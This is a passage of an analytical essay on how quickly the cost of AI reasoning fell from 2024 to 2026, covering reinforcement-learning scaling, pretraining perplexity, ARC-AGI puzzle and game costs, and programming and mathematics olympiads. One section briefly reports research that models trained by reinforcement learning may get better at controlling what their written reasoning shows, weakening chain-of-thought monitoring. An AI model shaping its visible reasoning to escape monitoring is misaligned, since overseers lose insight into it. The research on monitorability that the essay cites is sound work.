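The gains also do not extend to every kind of task. On about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones. They were barely better on a test of creative writing and on one of guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suggest that developers find it harder to train for tasks like writing, where no program can check the answer.

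### The returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord also estimated how much reinforcement learning it would take to match a given increase in test-time compute. OpenAI published two charts of o1's AIME scores, one against test-time compute and one against the compute used for reinforcement learning. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord found that the line in the second chart was about half as steep. A 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

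Half the slope on a logarithmic compute axis means that the same gain requires the square of the increase in compute. If a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds s points and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds s/2, then a 100-fold increase in test-time compute adds 2s points, and reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase to match it. Ord checked this against o3's training curve and the steps from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5, and found them broadly consistent.

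Ord points out that reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could increase it by 10 or 100 times before doubling the total cost of training. Later increases are expensive. Starting from the $1 million estimate for R1, a 10,000-fold increase would cost $10 billion at constant prices. Spread over ten billion answers, that is a dollar per answer, about the same as making a one-cent answer 100 times longer. Training would be cheaper than longer answers only if the model gave more than ten billion answers and the training didn't also make them longer.

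Epoch AI advises against relying on the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, the lines are based on few points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If o1's slope doubled, the required increase would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and developers may already have made such an improvement. Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that earlier ones could not do with any amount of test-time compute. Comparing slopes on a test where both reinforcement learning and test-time compute can raise scores misses those gains.

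### Pretraining and reasoning without written steps

Ord's analysis started from the premise that the growth of pretraining had stalled, and new data from OpenAI suggest that this was roughly true of its own models at the time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages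 of training and the move to reasoning models.

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows how much those stages could add. The two models had roughly the same log-perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning, but o3 also reasons for much longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning. Pachocki thinks most other methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. If he is right, harnessing that intelligence still produced a gain equal to most of three years of progress.

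Pretraining has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's data, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The typical probability given to the right token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test data.

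The change matters for how much computation an answer takes, because pretraining seems to improve what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models with lower log-perplexity reasoned better without written steps, and that some changes to the network's design also helped. Reinforcement learning could instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning showed. So there may be two ways to reduce the computation needed to get a right answer. Reinforcement learning makes a right answer more likely on each attempt, and better pretraining lets a model reach it with fewer written steps.

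Models still perform much worse without written reasoning than with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that models such as GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning, succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. With written reasoning, horizons have grown about twice as fast since GPT-4. If both trends continued, tasks of a length that models first managed with written reasoning two years after GPT-4 would become possible without it about four years after GPT-4, and the delay would be greater for longer tasks.

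Fewer written steps don't always mean less computation, either. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), notes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes each token through the same layers several times. Such a model can do more reasoning before it writes anything, but each extra pass takes computation, so a count of its tokens would understate the computation used to produce an answer.

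## The record of the ARC puzzles, 2024 to 2026

Training can turn the results of an expensive search into cheap answers, but laboratory experiments don't show how long this takes in practice. In less than 14 months, it became possible to match o3-preview's best score on the ARC puzzles for less than ARC Prize had paid people to solve them. Six months later, matching it cost two cents a puzzle. ARC Prize has also released two harder tests, whose results help show how much the cheap models can do beyond the original puzzles.

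### How a puzzle works

François Chollet published the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from about three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A language model receives the colours as numbers. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the solver has two attempts at each test grid, and the rules require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes. Every puzzle has a different rule, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

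Most of the scores below come from a "semi-private" set of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't publish these, but it has to send them to AI companies' servers to test their models, so they could leak. Developers can train on a separate public set.

People find the puzzles easy but not trivial. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average crowd worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that a person takes about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

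### What o3-preview's success cost

At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize ran o3-preview at two budgets. With six samples per puzzle, the model scored 75.7% for $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% for $4,560. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase in computation.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so o3-preview cost about 5 times as much as a person at the small budget and about 900 times as much at the large one. The relevant ratio depends on which people the model has to match. On the public evaluation puzzles, o3-preview scored 82.8% at the small budget of six samples, above the crowd workers' average. The ratio of 900 applies to a higher standard, and even at the large budget the model scored below the two people who got 97% and 98%.

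The human price is also debatable. Five dollars for 30 seconds of work is $600 an hour, far more than most people earn. At $20 an hour, the same 30 seconds costs 17 cents, and the cost gap at the large budget rises to a factor of about 27,000.

### Ord's five-year forecast

In the Forethought essay, published a month after the announcement, Ord estimated that the cost of solving a puzzle would take about five years to fall from about $3,000 to $3, the cost of having an untrained person solve it. He assumed a fourfold fall each year, based on Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year and that compute gets about 1.4 times cheaper a year.

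Ord concluded that OpenAI had previewed what the same money should buy in 2030. His best guess was that AI systems would exceed 88% at human-level cost in "less than 6 years", though he expected it to take years.

The prices that followed fell much faster:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
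| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025) quotes ARC Prize's announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro was about 390 times more efficient than o3-preview had been a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have been the first model with a verified score above 87.5% for under $5. It also cost less than Ord's $3. Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026 (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.6*), less than 14 months after the o3 announcement. The two-cent result, from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), cost less than even the 17 cents that a person would earn at $20 an hour.

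Ord's forecast was therefore too slow by a factor of more than four, and ARC Prize's vaguer prediction of "a fairly short timeline" was right. Ord's error came almost entirely from assuming that the price would fall fourfold a year. Between o3-preview and Opus 4.6, it fell about 2,400-fold, or roughly 1,000-fold a year. Over the whole period to July 2026, the rate was about 2,100-fold a year.

### Fewer samples, then cheaper tokens

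The price fell about 228,000-fold in total, from $4,560 to two cents. Cutting o3-preview's samples from 1,024 to six lowered its price about 175-fold, from $4,560 to $26, and that saving was available on the first day to anyone willing to accept a score of 75.7%. The remaining 1,300-fold fall, from $26 to two cents, required new models and came with a score 13 points higher.

Making the 175-fold saving while keeping the higher score also required new models. OpenAI had gained 11.8 points by taking about a thousand extra samples per puzzle, and later models had to gain those points another way. GPT-5.2 Pro did so at less than half the cost of o3-preview with six samples.

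Token prices suggest that the cost per puzzle fell during 2025 because models used far fewer tokens. ARC Prize's figure for o3-preview assumes $80 per million tokens, and the larger budget used 57 million tokens per puzzle. According to Willison, OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro. At that price, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 tokens, not much more than o3-preview used in a single sample. The token count therefore fell by a factor of at least 820, while the price per token about doubled. Vahdati and colleagues also attribute most of the 390-fold fall in cost to fewer parallel attempts. However, token counts may exaggerate the saving in computation. A token from GPT-5.2 Pro cost 12 times as much as one from the ordinary GPT-5.2, and part of that difference may pay for computation not listed on the bill.

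In the next eight months, the price of a similar score fell another 580-fold, to about two cents. Cheaper tokens must account for much of that drop, because two cents at GPT-5.2 Pro's rate buys only about 120 tokens, barely enough to write out a small answer grid, let alone reason about it. The change in these months was mostly from an expensive model to a cheap one, whereas in the first year it was mostly from search to a better model.

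Even if we ignore the extra samples, the price fell 1,300-fold in 19 months, or about 85-fold a year, which is much faster than Ord assumed. Because DeepSeek's price is rounded to the nearest cent, the true annual rate could be anywhere from about 75-fold to 100-fold. Ord's fourfold rate described the compute needed for a given level of performance in general, and developers can evidently improve much faster on one well-known test.

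A forecast starting from the cheaper of the two o3-preview results would have been more accurate. At $26 a puzzle, the cost gap was only a factor of about 5, which would close in about 14 months even if prices fell only fourfold a year. By then Opus 4.6 was available at less than $2 a puzzle. It also scored 17 points higher than o3-preview had with six samples, which a simple price forecast would not have predicted.

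### How far to trust the comparison

Nobody bought o3-preview's answers, so its price is a guess. ARC Prize revised its figures in March 2025 to match the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and again in December 2025 to match o3-pro. One row of its results table still seems to use the March rate, which works out to about $600 per million tokens. At that rate, the 1,024-sample run would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle. The total fall in price could therefore be 150,000-fold, using Ord's $3,000 a puzzle, or 1.7 million-fold, using $34,000. Both are far larger than a fourfold yearly fall would produce. The uncertainty affects only the other part of the fall, because the 175-fold part compares two budgets for the same model and doesn't depend on the token price.

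The price also depends on the puzzles. On the public evaluation set, the same 1,024-sample configuration used fewer than half as many tokens per puzzle, which lowers the price to $1,900. All these prices are what companies charge, including any profit or discount. If DeepSeek accepts a smaller profit margin than OpenAI, comparing OpenAI's price for a premium model with DeepSeek's price for a small one overstates how much the underlying cost fell.

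OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize never tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. If it helped a lot, an untuned model would have needed a larger budget to reach 87.5%, and the table understates how far prices have fallen for untuned models.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did not match o3-preview, and customers could not buy that level of performance for several months. ARC Prize found that the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On high, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from o3-preview, adjusted for chat and other products, and had less test-time compute.

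A more serious doubt is whether later models were trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) believed that models were overfitting to its first two tests, becoming good at these kinds of puzzle in a way that might not carry over to other problems. It could not tell whether this had happened "incidentally or intentionally", or how much it had raised scores. The evidence came from the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses.

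Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat the process millions of times. The secret puzzles would then closely resemble ones the model had already solved. This is the same loop of search and training that made AlphaGo Zero strong, applied to a narrow set of puzzles. It would reduce or remove the need to search during the test.

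Small specialised systems show how far such preparation can go. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That is a little more than the released o3 scored at its low setting, though the small network can't hold a conversation or write a program. When ARC Prize announced o3-preview's results, it also mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. A score of about 80% may therefore have been fairly cheap from the start if specialised systems are counted. The table shows a sharp fall in the price of getting a high score from a general-purpose model, but if that model has been trained on ARC puzzles, it differs less from a specialised system than it seems to.

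The price of scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 collapsed, but the price of reasoning about unfamiliar problems may not have fallen with it. New tests are a better way to find out.

### A harder test in the same format

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1 but combines several rules in each puzzle or makes a rule depend on context. A puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but an average person scores about 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large compute budget.

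The released o3 did far worse than that on the second test. ARC Prize measured 1.9% at the low setting and 2.9% at the medium one, for $1.22 and $2.52 a puzzle. This doesn't show what o3-preview would have scored with 1,024 samples, but it was a clear warning, because the released model had solved half of the first test, which looked the same.

Scores then rose from under 3% to over 90% in about 15 months. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for the model in its title.

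The second test also had an expensive success that soon became cheap. The company Poetiq built a program that has Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them and improve them in a loop. ARC Prize found that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, a 38-fold increase. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% without Poetiq's loop for four cents a puzzle, about one 800th of the price.

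Early in 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. That gap has nearly closed for the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. But ARC Prize's suspicion about practice covers ARC-AGI-2 as well, and developers can generate endless puzzles in either test's format. High scores on both tests are therefore only modest evidence of general ability.

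### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, the controls and how to win by trying things. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The semi-private set has 55 games, which ARC Prize designed to differ from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

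The scoring penalises trial and error. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The designers also rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

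However, only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can consider thousands of plans before each move without losing points. The score therefore rules out brute force in the game, but not in the model's reasoning, where it would raise the cost of running the model.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5%. That model, Opus 4.6, had just brought the cost of the first ARC test below the cost of human work. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% two weeks later. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a total cost of $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

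At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. That had been true of earlier entries. The winner of a 2025 preview contest explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination, and it scored 12.6%. Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game's rules and its own plans, much as a careful human player might. On this test at least, Astra's success is hard to attribute to many blind attempts.

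### How much of the score came from the software around the model

Astra's result depends heavily on how ARC Prize connected the model to the games. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. A second setup, the Provider Adapter, uses features of OpenAI's own service that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

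| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The technology news site TNW objected to how people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. Its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 got that score in the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already said in the summer that GPT-5.6 could beat Opus 5's 30.2% with two additional settings, so the 7.8% probably understated GPT-5.6's ability.

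Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the extra software contributes. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. In research for the test's launch, software that a team at Duke University had designed with a few public games in mind raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and it worked on nearly all of them, including ones that OpenAI had not seen. It seems fair to credit the higher score to Astra, as long as nobody compares it with another model's score in the standard setup.

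The table also shows that more reasoning can lower the total cost, the reverse of the usual relation. In the Provider Adapter, each increase in reasoning effort lowered the bill, which was 26% smaller at the maximum setting than with no reasoning. In the standard setup, the maximum setting cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored much higher, although the pattern in between was less regular. This is probably because every action requires another call to the model, which has to process the game state again. A model that thinks longer before it acts can finish in fewer actions and save more than the extra thinking costs.

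By contrast, o3-preview needed 172 times the computation to score 12 more points. Preserving the model's reasoning also saved money. On games that both setups solved at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Some of the cost of a first success is therefore waste, such as working out the same thing repeatedly, which better software can remove without changing the model.

### What a game costs

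If the $18,817 covers one run of each of the 55 games, Astra cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. A game completed by a person therefore cost about $17.78. At $342 a game, Astra cost about 19 times as much.

But people often fail, and ARC Prize paid for failed attempts too. If half of all attempts succeed, a completed game costs $12.78 / 0.5 + $5, or about $31, and the gap falls to a factor of 11. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it. At that minimum success rate, a completed game would cost about $69 and the gap would be a factor of 5. But testers earned about $77 an hour before bonuses. At $20 an hour, a successful attempt, which typically took eight minutes, would cost less than $3, making Astra more than 100 times as expensive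 as a person.

Closing a 19-fold gap with human cost would take about two years if prices fell fourfold a year, and about five months if they fell 1,000-fold a year, as they did between o3-preview and Opus 4.6. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, but ARC Prize's table of results doesn't include prices, so it's too early to say which rate is closer to the current one.

Even without a further fall in cost, the cost gap for the first near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 was much smaller than the gap for o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which was a factor of about 900. Developers achieved the ARC-AGI-3 score mainly with better models and paid less extra for repeated attempts.

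ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that it showed human-level intelligence in general. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most work. Developers may also have trained on similar games in the more than five months between the test's release and Astra's. The test's designers had said that such training could raise scores without improving a system at anything else.

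### Equal scores on one test, unequal on the next

Cheap models now do nearly as well as the best ones on the first test, but most of them can hardly play the games at all. These scores come from ARC Prize:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
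| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have the same score on the first test and differ by about two points on the second, but Sonnet's score on the third is 28 times as high. The first two scores give no reason to expect this gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to the model that solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for two cents, beats o3-preview's best score by seven points. However, it scores under 6% on games that the public can learn in a few minutes.

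Some of the difference may come from the software the models run in. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above its result in the standard setup, so the table evidently includes runs that use a provider's own features. Smaller developers may not offer equivalent features. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the games, completed all the levels when it ran in software from Nvidia, so a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability.

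The cheap models have also had little time to catch up. DeepSeek's October version appeared six weeks after Astra, whereas on the first test a two-cent model matched o3-preview's 87.5% after 19 months. DeepSeek's score on the games rose from 3.3% to 5.8% between its previous version and the October one, released five weeks later.

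## Programming contests and mathematics

The ARC puzzles are a single family of tests, so the steep fall in the cost of solving them could be a special case. Programming contests and mathematics olympiads offer a partial check. AI systems first did well at both by making huge numbers of attempts or computing for days, and the organisers set new problems every year, which limits how much a model can have practised on the exact questions. The record is weaker on cost because developers have often announced a score without saying what they spent to get it, so the number of samples or hours of computation has to serve as a proxy.

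### AlphaCode's mass sampling

In a programming contest, entrants read a problem and write a program, which a server runs on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described the first AI system to do about as well as a typical entrant. For each problem, AlphaCode wrote a very large number of programs and threw away those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved and submitted at most ten. Later papers differ on how many programs it generated. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives up to a million per problem for both AlphaCode and its successor, AlphaCode 2. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) gives about 100,000 for AlphaCode and a million for AlphaCode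 2.

In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants, and its developers estimated its rating at 1238. OpenAI's o1-preview had a rating of 1258 in 2024 without AlphaCode's sampling and filtering system. Matching AlphaCode's rating without that system took about two and a half years, more than twice as long as the equivalent step took on the ARC puzzles. The two ratings come from different contests. There is no published price for AlphaCode's runs, so the financial saving is unknown.

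General progress in language models had not closed the gap. GPT-4o, a far more capable model than anything available in early 2022, was rated only 808. Ratings jumped with the arrival of reasoning models, as scores on the ARC puzzles did.

### The informatics olympiads

OpenAI used a method much like AlphaCode's at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours for six problems and can make up to 50 submissions on each. Each problem is divided into subtasks that are scored separately, and the maximum total score is 600. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming to produce o1-ioi, then drew 10,000 samples from it for each subtask.

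To choose among the samples, the team had the model write programs that generated 256 random test inputs, then grouped the samples that gave identical outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned score, with penalties for failed tests, and submitted samples from the top-ranked groups. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing and with two later systems.

| System and contest | Samples | Submissions per problem | Score |
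|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 50, at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 50, by the hand-built method | 213 |
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, IOI 2024 | 1,024 per problem | 50, those with the most reasoning | 396 |
| gpt-oss-120b, IOI 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 50, at random | 300 |
| gpt-oss-120b, IOI 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 50, by a tournament | 447 |

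A gold medal in 2024 took about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi scored 362, so it had written programs good enough for gold. Under the contest's rules, it couldn't identify enough of them and finished in the 49th percentile. The 362 points are closer to a measure of coverage (whether good programs were among those it wrote) than to a contest result, because the official grader's scores were used to select the best programs.

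OpenAI published o3's score in February 2025, about five months after the contest. With only 50 submissions, o3 beat the score o1-ioi got without the submission limit. It used about a tenth as many samples per problem as o1-ioi had used per subtask. OpenAI chose o3's submissions with a crude rule, taking the 50 samples on which the model had spent the most computation.

Such a simple rule was enough because o3 had learned to do much of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously right, then compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. Within each sample, o3 now did checks that engineers had built around o1-ioi. This is what the preview view would predict, though the saving in computation is uncertain because o3's samples may have been much longer than o1-ioi's, and a count of samples doesn't measure their length.

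OpenAI won gold again at the 2025 olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025), it used general-purpose models and only light supporting software this time. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used. In October 2025 they reached the gold standard with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. They had the model compare programs in pairs and submitted the ones that won most often. Mass sampling let this weaker model catch up with a stronger one, but it took a lot of compute. The method scored 332 with 50 samples per subtask and 447 with 5,000, a gain of about 57 points for each tenfold increase in samples.

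At that time, a single run of an ordinary model was not enough to match the best human contestants. *LiveOIBench*, a test built from recent informatics olympiads, found that GPT-5 was the best of 34 models and beat most contestants, but fell short of the top medallists.

A year later, a single run was enough for a high score. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem as a coding agent, with no feedback from the official grader until the attempt is over. Averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 olympiads, Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% at $5.31 a problem, GPT-6.1 Sol 96.9% at $1.26, and GPT-5.6 Luna 61.8% at $0.58. Luna's average is slightly above the share of points o1-ioi got with 10,000 submissions. Models may have seen the older problems in training, but Gemini 4 Argon also got full marks on the 2026 set, which came out after its training.

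These prices are below any plausible cost of hiring a person. Contestants have an average of 100 minutes per problem, which would cost about $33 at $20 an hour, and people who can win gold medals charge more than $20 an hour. The very cheapest models do not yet perform as well, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does well on the first two ARC tests but scored 40% on the olympiad problems.

### Twelve out of twelve

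In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, and the experimental model solved the last one, which took nine submissions. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the other 11 were right on the first submission, and reports that the models could run code but had no internet access.

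With so few submissions, the official grader can't have filtered out many wrong solutions. But OpenAI did not say how many candidates the models wrote for each submission, so the result could have taken two samples per problem or thousands.

Google's Gemini solved ten of the 12 problems in the same contest. About six months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported the same number for an open model with 30 billion parameters. That model needed many more tries, solving eight of its ten problems within 100 submissions, and was worse than Gemini at recognising a right answer. No cost was published for solving all 12, so there is no gap to measure, though the later olympiad prices suggest that a similar score would now be cheap.

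### AlphaProof's days of computation

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, which contestants attempt in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, and a separate geometry system solved one.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean using a neural network and a tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates many variants of the problem, learns from trying to prove them, and returns to the original. Unlike ordinary test-time compute, this training changes the network's weights, but only to solve that one problem. Each of AlphaProof's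 three olympiad solutions took two to three days of such training.

The team measured the effect of these budgets on past problems. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved (no geometry) | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

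On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase added between four and five points across the whole range, close to the five points that o3-preview gained on the ARC puzzles. A model that could improve only at this rate would stay far below 100%.

Training had a much larger effect than search. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search, a level that earlier versions could not reach with far more search. That training took about 80,000 TPU-days, as much computation as attempting 160 problems at the largest compute budget.

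The mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that people would also have scored higher with three days per problem, but he thought AlphaProof's solving times were "likely to come down as efficiency gains are made" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems*).

Solving times fell within a year because general language models replaced AlphaProof, not because its training during the test became more efficient. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of Gemini had scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. An experimental OpenAI model also reached gold.

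A system can meet the time limit and still use a lot of compute, because it can run many attempts in parallel. Neither company seems to have published how much compute it used for the contest. Redwood Research suspects that some of the key advances behind the gold medals were ways to make good use of much more compute relative to human cost.

### The same 30 points for 4,800 GPU-hours or 12 cents

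Open models caught up over the following year. In May 2026, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* reported gold-level results for a small model with about 30 billion parameters. Three olympiad gold medallists graded its proofs, and the paper reported the lowest of their scores.

The best-documented case is NVIDIA's official entry to the 2026 contest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three versions of a large open model. For each problem, the system first wrote 384 proofs and collected 16 judgments of each from its own models. If no proof received unanimous approval, it revised the best ones in up to eight rounds. It then compared the finalists using 48 further judgments of each. The official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff.

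The run took 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $5, that is $24,000, or $4,000 a problem, about as much as o3-preview cost per ARC puzzle. Much of that compute was unnecessary, because within 1,464 GPU-hours the system had already found all six proofs it submitted. Continuing the search past the deadline produced a better attempt at one problem, and independent graders judged that attempt worth four points out of seven, but the search made no further progress on another problem.

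Other systems did better at the same contest. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced full marks. Neither company seems to have published what its run cost.

The next month, the coding-software company Cline published *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), which lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 42 out of 42 for $3.23 and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 30 out of 42 for 12 cents. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the NVIDIA entry's score at perhaps one 200,000th of the cost.

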